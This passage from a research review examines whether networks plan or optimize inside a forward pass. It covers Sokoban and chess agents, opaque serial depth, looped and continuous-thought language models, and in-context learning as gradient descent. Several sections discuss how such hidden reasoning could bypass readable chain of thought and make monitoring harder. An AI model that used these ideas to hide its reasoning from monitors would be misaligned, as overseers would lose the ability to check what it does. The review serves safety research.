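
High ratings therefore don't settle whether a network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network of Ruoss and colleagues resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned look-ahead too. Confirming that would take the same kinds of intervention on that network. Even if a network does look ahead internally, that doesn't replace a real search. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy network was rated 2,292 on its own, and Leela was rated 2,858 with a tree search of 400 simulations. With that gap, the version with search should take about 96% of the points against the version without it.

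### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used only rewards to train an agent, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), to play the game, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The DRC has a hidden state laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square, and carries this state from one step to the next. The usual version runs three layers three times before each action.

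After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of test levels. A large ResNet, a standard network without recurrence, solved 96%, and an agent with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%. The DRC also solved more levels when it could run extra computation before acting. Guez and colleagues counted such behavior as planning, whatever mechanism produced it. But a good enough set of heuristics might produce the same behavior.

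Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the mechanism. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

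Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, which saves work because two short searches can meet in the middle. In some levels the agent began with a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one.

To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to discourage the short route and point toward the start of the long one. When the choice concerned the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the long route 90–99% of the time, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28–34% for random edits of similar size. When the choice concerned a box's path, it did so 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random edits.

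Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed on harder levels that the DRC represents and uses a plan. Their box probe predicted movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They were less sure that the DRC searches by comparing several plans and choosing the best. They found no sign that it held alternative plans at the same time, and no activations that assigned each plan a value. The benefit of extra thinking didn't correlate with the number of positions an A* search would have to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC improves one plan step by step.

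*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in more detail. Parts of the hidden state, called path channels, each represent pushing a box in one direction. A strong activation on a square means the agent plans to push a box in that direction from there. Small filters connecting neighboring squares then extend the path forward from boxes and backward from targets. These filters partly act as a transition model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position.

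Activation strength partly serves as a value function. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative take over. On this account, the DRC evaluates continuations locally and doesn't need a score for a whole plan, which could explain why Taufeeque and colleagues didn't find one.

### How the agent uses and obtains extra time

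When Taufeeque and colleagues made the DRC wait six steps before acting, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Waiting longer than 16 steps reduced the benefit slightly. Extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. It also kept the network from placing its first box too early in levels where that box could block the others. Six waiting steps add 54 layers of sequential computation without adding any weights. That is slightly more than the total of 50 sequential steps assumed in Vendrov's argument against search.

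The agent's plan improves while it waits to act. Bush and colleagues found that their probes predicted the agent's later behavior more accurately over 15 extra runs through the network. They also tested versions of the agent saved during training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the researchers could decode its plans well with the probes.

The DRC also learns to gain extra time to plan. It sometimes paces in a circle early in a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. They then trained a second agent that could also do nothing, for a slightly smaller penalty than moving. This second agent spent the same total number of steps in cycles but did nothing on more of them, which suggests that the DRC paces to delay.

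The agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing a level. A six-step delay loses 0.6 points, which the agent recovers on average if the delay raises its chance of finishing by six percentage points. The true threshold is lower because an agent stuck in an unsolvable level keeps losing points. Training selected a behavior that gives the network more inference compute, even though the reward penalizes time.

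As the agent trained, extra thinking steps helped it more on hard levels and less on medium ones. This fits the earlier example of the child learning logic puzzles.

### How closely these networks fit the definition

Of these networks, the DRC comes closest to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It builds possible routes, drops those that fail and acts on what remains. But it seems to compare routes piece by piece, so whether it counts as an optimizer depends on whether scoring parts of a route satisfies the definition.

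*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) draws 11 criteria from the findings of Bush and colleagues, and these have the same gap. Four concern plans that probes can read, four concern how the agent builds and revises those plans, and three concern interventions. None requires the agent to assign values to rival plans and choose the one with the highest value, so an agent could meet all 11 by repairing its routes until they worked.

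Du and Chung used the list to test AI research agents, which received the trained DRC but not the original results. The agents recovered 8.3 of the 11 findings on average but missed the bidirectional search. This is limited support for the original study, since Chung worked on both papers and the agents' underlying models may have been trained on the first.

Leela clearly looks ahead in some positions, and Cruz's results suggest that it can compare two lines of play. But its look-ahead is shallow and varies with the type of position, and a preference for safe moves can override it. In the system built by Ruoss and colleagues, the only certain comparison happens in the program outside the network that picks the highest-scoring move.

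The DRC is unusually well suited to iterative computation because it reuses its layers, keeps a memory and stores information about each square in a matching position. Some of these features may not be essential. Guez and colleagues found that a network with nine different layers instead of repeated ones learned more slowly at first but reached similar performance. Bush's and Taufeeque's teams also both found evidence of plans in a ResNet. Leela has no recurrence, so its look-ahead has to fit within 15 layers.

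The training also favored search in both games. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights on 900,000 different levels, which leaves fewer than two weights per level for storing solutions. The levels all follow the same rules, and according to the 2019 argument, this kind of task diversity should favor search. Leela was trained on the results of a tree search, so it was rewarded for predicting what the search would find.

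## How far language models can plan without writing their steps down

The game-playing networks had to do all their planning in their activations. A language model can also plan in its chain of thought, where people may be able to read it. A standard transformer uses extra inference compute to generate more tokens, but the forward pass for each token has the same number of layers. The extra compute therefore gives the model much more room for written search but almost no more room for hidden search between two tokens. Some newer designs remove this limit.

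### Serial depth

A network can do billions of multiplications at once within a layer, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. In a standard transformer, information moves only upward through the layers, so the last layer's result can reach the first layer only as a token that the model writes and then reads.

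Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how far a language model can plan without writing its steps down. They break the network into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. They restart the count at every token people can read and call the result opaque serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

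Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the model's width, S is the text's length in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, reading 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 steps. Doubling the text length adds only 60 steps. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out roughly 250 million steps in sequence, but it still has only about 5,000 between one token and the next.

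Sheffield and colleagues found that no open-weight model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000, and that depth had grown slowly in recent years. Their measure counts a token as readable if the model originally learned it from human-readable material, even if later training garbles the chain of thought. A low depth therefore limits how much reasoning can bypass the text, but people may still not understand the text.

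### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model reads the list of swaps and has to say where each cup ends up. If the model can write, it can note the new arrangement after every swap, however long the list is. Within one forward pass it needs a shortcut, such as combining neighboring swaps into pairs in one layer, pairs into fours in the next, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, so a long enough list would need more layers than the network has.

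Theorists have proved that transformers with fixed depth and realistic numerical precision can compute only what very shallow circuits can. If a widely believed conjecture is true, such circuits can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length. Chain of thought removes this limit, since William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer that writes enough steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

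Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a 1987 proof about planning in Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. If another widely believed conjecture is true, the proof implies that low-depth circuits can't solve these problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

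These theorems apply to problems that grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular model can plan six steps ahead or sixty. The pairing shortcut also shows that a network of modest depth can handle many steps. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, reports that the circuit experts he consulted think a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The theorems also cover only which procedures could fit into a network, not which ones training will find.

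### Path-finding on star graphs

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how far ahead models learn to plan in training without writing their steps down. The task uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the center and the node at the end of one branch. It must then name the first node on that branch without writing anything else.

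For example, suppose the branches from the center, node 8, are 8–3–6–1 and 8–5–2–4, and the target is 4. The model has to work out that 4 connects to 2 and 2 connects to 5, so the answer is 5. The branches look alike from the center, so rules of thumb don't help. Xu and colleagues define the planning depth as the number of nodes on each branch, not counting the center, so the depth here is three.

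The researchers trained each model on problems of a single depth and scored only its final answer, so a model that could trace only part of the route did no better than one that guessed. They tested five numbers of branches, ranging from two to ten, and counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than guessing with at least one of them.

| Model | Setting | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
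| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models easily handled more branches but could plan only slightly deeper. The small transformer first learned to name an arbitrary neighbor of the center, which is right half the time when there are two branches. At depth three, its accuracy then jumped to nearly perfect. At depth four, it never made that jump and started memorizing its training examples instead. Giving it 32 layers didn't help.

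The models could carry out longer plans than they could learn directly. The best models trained on problems of depth five did better than guessing at depth eight, but no model trained on problems of depth six, seven or eight did better than guessing. Discovering the procedure was therefore harder than carrying it out. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out each step, it solved problems of depth 20 after only 20 training updates.

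Gradually removing the written steps during training also enabled the small transformer to solve two-branch problems of depth six internally, twice the depth it had learned to solve without this method. The method didn't fully extend to more complex graphs.

A model can solve the task without comparing alternatives, because only one route leads back from the end of a branch. The small network's attention suggests that it followed this route backward. The experiments therefore measure how long a procedure a model can learn to carry out without writing it down when training doesn't reward partial progress. Learning to search through branching plans in this way would probably be at least as hard. But seven steps is only a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn to do, because the researchers couldn't fine-tune it, and stronger models now exist.

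### Learning deeper look-ahead from easier problems

Earlier experiments had reached much greater depths by mixing easy and hard problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on networks of one-way connections. Given a start node and a goal node, it had to name the next node on a path between them. When the training set had equal shares of problems needing each number of look-ahead steps from one to 20, the transformer became almost perfect at all of them. A model trained on ordinary random networks, where deep problems were extremely rare, did poorly on problems that needed five steps.

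Xu and colleagues call the even mixture an implicit curriculum. Learning to solve one-step problems already reduces the model's error, and two-step problems only require repeating the same step. The mixture therefore makes the long procedure reachable, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. For language models, planning without writing steps down may depend on whether the training data contains enough problems of intermediate difficulty.

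Saparov and colleagues also reconstructed how the network solved the task. For each node, the network keeps a record of the other nodes reachable from it. If node 1's record includes node 3, and node 3's record includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's record. Each layer can at most double how far the records reach, and the network updates all the records in parallel. This is closer to search than tracing a single branch backward, because the network covers many routes and uses the goal to choose among them. But it only checks whether a route leads to the goal, without scoring how good it is.

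The method was hard to learn on larger graphs. With the number of layers fixed at eight, the chance that a training run succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't learn more reliably. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier, but the model still struggled with large graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved by construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with k layers, for any k of at least three, can use the doubling method to look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps before each move.

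| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |

The first two layers organize the list of connections and record each node's neighbors. Each middle layer doubles the range of these records, and the last layer chooses a move to a node that has the goal within its range. If no such move exists, the transformer continues an ordinary depth-first search. The transformer doesn't necessarily choose the shortest path, and its width has to grow with the number of nodes.

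Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights for this construction by hand. Their proof about learning covers a simpler two-layer transformer that writes out a depth-first search without extra look-ahead. They fix the first layer and much of the second, and train only the part of the second that decides where to attend. The training data consists of one small graph, in which several dead ends branch off from one node, with its nodes relabeled in every possible way. A written record shows the search entering and leaving each dead end. Gradient descent then learns a rule that works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes.

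The proof therefore shows that a transformer can learn to search in writing from carefully chosen demonstrations of every step. It doesn't show that training would find the hidden look-ahead. By the formula, eight layers are enough to look 33 steps ahead and 32 layers are enough for more than 500 million, but Xu and colleagues' transformers got stuck at three steps with either number. (Their networks also read only from left to right, while the construction lets every position see the whole input.)

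### Planning ahead in a production model

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that the activations at the line break represented the words "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

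The interventions are good evidence that the model chose an ending in advance and wrote toward it. Since it represented two possible endings at once, it may also have been choosing between them. But the study doesn't show the model working out a line for each ending and comparing the lines. Learned associations can produce rhyming words, and the model then only has to pick one that fits the topic.

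The plan was also short, covering a single word at the end of a line. In chess or a mathematical proof, each step changes which later steps are possible, so planning requires keeping track of much more. The researchers' tracing method captures only part of a model's computation, and they used it on selected examples. Their study therefore shows that a production model sometimes plans ahead, but doesn't establish how far ahead it can plan.

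### Looped layers

Some models do extra reasoning in their hidden states instead of written text. A looped transformer does this by running some of its layers more than once for each token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice, so each token goes through 44 layers but the model stores weights for only 22. The rule of thumb for inference compute therefore has to count looped parameters once for each repetition.

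In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat a block of layers as many times as its users choose. It averaged 32 loops during training and could make use of 64 afterward. Its training needed no examples of written reasoning.

When a model loops through its layers within a token, its hidden depth grows with the number of loops per token but not with the number of tokens, because each token still passes information to later ones in much the same way as in an ordinary transformer. Looping therefore doesn't create an unlimited hidden memory. A 60-layer model that loops twice has about the same serial depth as a 120-layer model that doesn't loop, but loops are much easier to add after training than layers are.

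Looping could also make a repeated procedure easier to learn. In the star-graph task, an ordinary transformer has to learn to follow a connection separately in several layers. A looped transformer could learn this once and use it in every repetition. Saparov and colleagues suggest that looped transformers might make search easier to learn. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, since none of the models they trained repeated its layers.

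*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which loops replace written steps, but the unwritten steps may be hard to learn from pre-training alone. With ten loops per token, only every tenth step would appear in the text, so next-token prediction would give the model no direct feedback on the nine steps in between. The paper suggests training the model on some of the intermediate states without making it write out every step.

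### Continuous thoughts

In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, a method that lets hidden reasoning continue across many passes. The model feeds its final hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input instead of reducing it to a token.

A hidden state can carry far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 131,072, though the model won't use all of them efficiently. Each continuous thought also increases the number of sequential steps the model can take before writing anything. In the 60-layer example, 1,000 continuous thoughts would allow about 5 million steps, compared with about 5,000 in an ordinary transformer.

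The Coconut paper reported that a single continuous thought could represent several possible next steps, so the model could follow them in parallel, much like a breadth-first search, and drop the less promising ones later. This is the closest result to hidden search in the work on latent reasoning in language models, but it came from a small model on artificial logic problems. Coconut's training also starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with continuous thoughts, so the result doesn't show that a model would discover the search if trained only on final answers.

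A design can also hide more reasoning when people can't read its intermediate states. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a block of text by revising it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary Gemma model if nobody can interpret what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if people can.

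### What looped models learn to do

Researchers know less about the procedures inside looped language models than about those inside the game-playing networks. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) examines a looped model trained to tell whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. On the inputs studied, the model had learned to update a small set of internal states step by step, and this procedure continued to work on longer strings. The researchers could imitate the model with a table that matched each state to an answer. The learned procedure is a real algorithm that takes more steps on longer problems, but it doesn't compare alternatives.

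*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies looped language models more generally and finds that the hidden state after each layer often settles on a fixed value as the loops continue, so that the model repeats the same cycle of computation. Within a loop, the layers often go through stages like those of an ordinary transformer. Once the states have settled, further loops can't produce anything new. This settling would fit a model that gradually improves one answer or one that has finished a search, but not one that keeps generating new candidates.

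So these studies provide no evidence that looped language models compare plans, although looping gives them more computation with which to do so. The Sokoban agent, which also repeats its layers, shows that reinforcement learning can train a network to use that computation for something close to search. If developers let language models loop for longer on hard problems and reward only the final answers, training could favor hidden search in the same way. More inference compute would make hidden search worthwhile most directly in this case, because it would allow more search inside the network without any of it being written as readable text.

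### Use by frontier developers

Press reports have linked at least two leading developers to looped layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of its Astra model. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited their use to keep the model's reasoning legible. In a Chinese news report, *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), 新智元 says that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) built a looped transformer into GLM-5.4, released on November 23, 2026.

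OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the serial depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would rule out the millions of hidden steps that long chains of continuous thoughts could allow. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

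They also note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Greater depth could be part of the reason, but the cause is unclear. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model might also need to write fewer steps.

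Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Sheffield's coauthors, responded to Pachocki with a further concern that even if Astra currently uses few loops, OpenAI might be able to raise the number easily, perhaps after a little more training. It is uncertain whether more loops would improve the model. According to an AI-written research summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops than Huginn's 32. Ouro used four, and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie used two. With the same compute, developers may currently gain more from extra parameters than from many loops, which would leave little reason to build models with very deep hidden reasoning.

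## Whether in-context learning is optimization inside the model

Besides planning moves or tracing paths, a network could optimize within a forward pass by fitting a small model to a prompt's examples of a new task and using that model to answer. Millidge mentioned this as a possible early case of direct optimization within a single pass. Researchers have since worked out how a transformer could do this and tested when training produces one that does.

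In-context learning means improving at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. For instance, a prompt might pair three English words with their French translations and then give a fourth English word. To analyze this exactly, researchers often use linear regression, where each target y is an input x multiplied by a hidden weight w, sometimes with random noise added. The prompt gives several pairs that share one w, followed by a new x, and the network predicts its y. Since w differs between prompts, the network has to infer it from the examples.

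### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one simplified attention layer can do the work of one step of gradient descent on the examples. Ordinary gradient descent would start from a guess for w and improve it by

new w = w + (r/n) × Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

Here n is the number of examples, r is the learning rate (which sets the size of the step), and Σ means adding up over the examples. The part in brackets is the error on example i. If w starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is

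prediction = (r/n) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

An attention layer calculates sums of this form. It turns each example into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and turns the new input into a third list, the query. It multiplies each key by the query to get that example's weight, then adds up the weighted values. If the keys and the query copy the inputs, the values copy the targets, and the layer multiplies the result by r/n, its output is exactly the prediction above. This requires linear attention, which uses the products of keys and queries directly as weights. Standard attention first applies softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

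Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit w = 2, and the new input is 3. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, the same prediction, without calculating w.

The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. The layer also subtracts its current prediction from each example's target, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind then adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, which is also the result of a second step of gradient descent. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the network can take before it answers.

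Training also finds this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten examples each, its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. After correcting for differences in scale, they averaged the trained weights with their hand-constructed ones, and the resulting layer performed equally well. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

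*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better on linear regression than one step of gradient descent. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) derives a similar result for predicting the next item in a sequence, under assumptions about the data and the starting weights. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition on the data under which a one-layer linear transformer learns to do gradient descent, and finds that when the condition fails, the trained network generally does something else.

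The original construction also needs each example's input and target to be in the same token. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to copy each target next to its input, and the second learned to take one gradient step. The network took about ten times as long to train, and its first layer needed softmax. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how larger transformers learn from context.

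### Optimizers learned from next-token prediction

In these experiments, the researchers trained the networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples, but language models only learn to predict the next token. So in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each item was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix W, plus some noise. W was different for each sequence, so to predict well, a network had to estimate it from the items so far.

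The researchers proposed that the network does this by reducing the total squared error

L(Φ) = ½ Σ |sₜ₊₁ − Φ sₜ|²

where sₜ is the item at step t and Φ is the network's current estimate of W. They called this the mesa-objective. Φ exists only in the activations and changes as the sequence continues, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Networks with one layer of linear attention learned almost exactly one step of gradient descent on this error. Deeper networks also transformed the inputs so that each step reduced the error more, a technique called preconditioning. Each attention head in a trained six-layer network could be described with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, with almost no loss of accuracy.

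Standard transformers with softmax behaved similarly. Their first layer paired neighboring items, which turned the sequence into a set of examples, and their later layers gave increasingly accurate estimates of the next item. As sequences got longer, the error of networks with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. After training only on sequences, the networks could also solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, although not optimally. So next-token prediction can produce an optimizer without explicitly training for one. However, the evidence comes from small networks and artificial data, and for the deeper networks it consists of probes and matching error curves, not a full account of the weights.

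### A solver built into the layer

If transformers use many layers to approximate the best fit, developers could instead build a layer that calculates it directly. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *MesaNet*, with language models of up to a billion parameters. For every token, a MesaNet layer finds the linear map that best predicts the values from the keys in the text so far, giving less weight to older text where the model has learned to forget it. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve such problems by improving an answer step by step.

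This is an unusually direct way to use inference compute for optimization. With zero solver steps, the layer is ordinary linear attention with a forgetting mechanism. Each step adds about as much computation as that simpler layer needs in total. In the main experiments, the model took 30 steps for every token. When the researchers let the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough, it averaged about nine steps and the model predicted text equally well. Taking fewer steps everywhere hurt predictions most late in the text, where some attention heads' fitting problems had become harder.

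On average, the billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text as well as an ordinary transformer trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The table compares the two models on other tests.

| Test | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that depends on distant text | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Recalling facts from the prompt | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words, with 100 examples | 10.1% | 7.0% |

MesaNet's main advantage over the transformer is that its memory doesn't grow with the text. Of the recurrent models in the comparison, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, MesaNet did best on recall and on reasoning about distant text. A transformer that could look back only 1,024 tokens, and so also needed a fixed amount of memory, did slightly better than MesaNet on reasoning (45.7%) but slightly worse on recall (40.8%). MesaNet recalls details less well than an ordinary transformer,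 partly because it has to compress everything it has read into its fixed memory, while the transformer can look back at every token.

In MesaNet, developers build the optimizer into the network as a form of hard-coded search. Training determines what each layer's keys and values contain, and therefore what the optimizer has to fit. With a mesa-optimizer, training would produce both the optimizer and what it has to fit. MesaNet's good results show that this kind of fitting is useful for language, but they don't show that ordinary language models learned to do it on their own.

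### Whether language models learn this way

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which the constructions prove for certain tasks. The second is that training language models on ordinary text produces such weights. They tested the second claim mainly on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

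In one test, researchers gave LLaMA the same eight examples in different orders. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the errors, so the order makes no difference, but LLaMA's predictions changed considerably. Reordering affected them more than it affected the predictions of copies of the model fine-tuned on those examples, even with training methods that process one example at a time.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with those after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists overlapped much less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning was also less effective. On a news classification test, it gave 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed hundreds to get results comparable to in-context learning with a few.

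This is good evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model fits a small internal model, because the researchers tested that idea by fine-tuning part of a single layer and had to guess which part corresponded to the internal model. The order test is also inconclusive, because later examples in a language model can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so several layers of gradient steps would not treat all examples alike.

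They also object that the hand-built construction requires more than 99.99% of the key and query weights to be zero, whereas LLaMA's are much less sparse. However, a network could store the same information along different directions in its activations and do the same computation with mostly nonzero weights.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reexamined a study by Dai and colleagues, who had reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's activations much as fine-tuning does. It added a comparison with untrained models, which can't learn from context. If the similarity came from a learned optimizer, these models should have scored much lower than the trained model. But when similarity was measured by changes in attention outputs, they scored at least as high on four of five datasets. A second measure, based on which tokens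 the model attended to, was less damaging to the learned-optimizer explanation, since the trained model scored higher on three of the five.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to expect a mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it. A version of gradient descent that trains each layer without information from later ones resembled in-context learning more closely. On a scale where 1 means changes in the same direction, the average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They point out that their criticism concerns fine-tuning of the language model itself. Their results don't rule out gradient descent on a much smaller model inside the activations, as in the linear regression experiments.

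### Faster methods and more steps

Other researchers agree that transformers optimize in context but think they use a faster method than gradient descent. In 2023, Deqing Fu and colleagues reported that the layers of a transformer trained on linear regression improve their predictions at about the rate of an iterative version of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. The table continues the earlier example, in which the right answer is 6.

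| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the fraction that remains, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. The preconditioning that von Oswald's team found in deeper networks also makes them converge faster than plain gradient descent, so the gradient descent and Newton accounts are closer than their names suggest. They differ on which algorithm the network runs, but in both, the network improves its fit from layer to layer.

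A chain of thought can provide more steps without more layers. In 2025, Jianhao Huang, Zixuan Wang and Jason Lee proved that a one-layer linear transformer can take only one gradient step if it has to answer immediately, but can learn to take many if it writes down each new estimate of w and reads it back. In the example, it would write 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and get as close to 2 as its token budget allowed. This is a clear case of more inference compute changing the algorithm that training produces. But the training data included the intermediate estimates, so the result doesn't show that rewarding only the final answer would teach the model to do this.

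### Memorizing tasks or learning a general procedure

In a Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model uses the examples to infer which of its training tasks it is facing, and averages over the plausible ones. Such a model can do well without being able to learn a new task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when a transformer can learn tasks that were not in its training. They varied the number of distinct regression tasks in training, which corresponds to N, the number of tasks in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model.

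With a limited set of training tasks, there are two natural strategies. A memorizing predictor stores the weights of all the training tasks. It compares the examples with each task and averages the tasks, giving each a share in proportion to

exp(−squared error on the examples ÷ (2 × noise variance))

A general predictor instead uses ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to the examples while pulling the weights slightly toward zero. It works for any task of this type, including tasks that weren't in training.

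Suppose training included only tasks with w = 1 and w = 2.5, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt again contains (1, 2) and (2, 4). The memorizing predictor gives nearly all the weight to 2.5, the closer of the two tasks, and predicts 7.5 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 10 ÷ 5.25 ≈ 1.9 and predicts 5.7, much closer to the 6 that w = 2 would give. But the memorizing predictor is the best possible on the tasks in the training set, so training rewards the network for imitating it.

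The main experiments used tasks with eight hidden weights and up to 16 examples per prompt. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more prompts from the same tasks made the transformer memorize more below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768) and generalize better above it, even though it could have scored better in training by memorizing.

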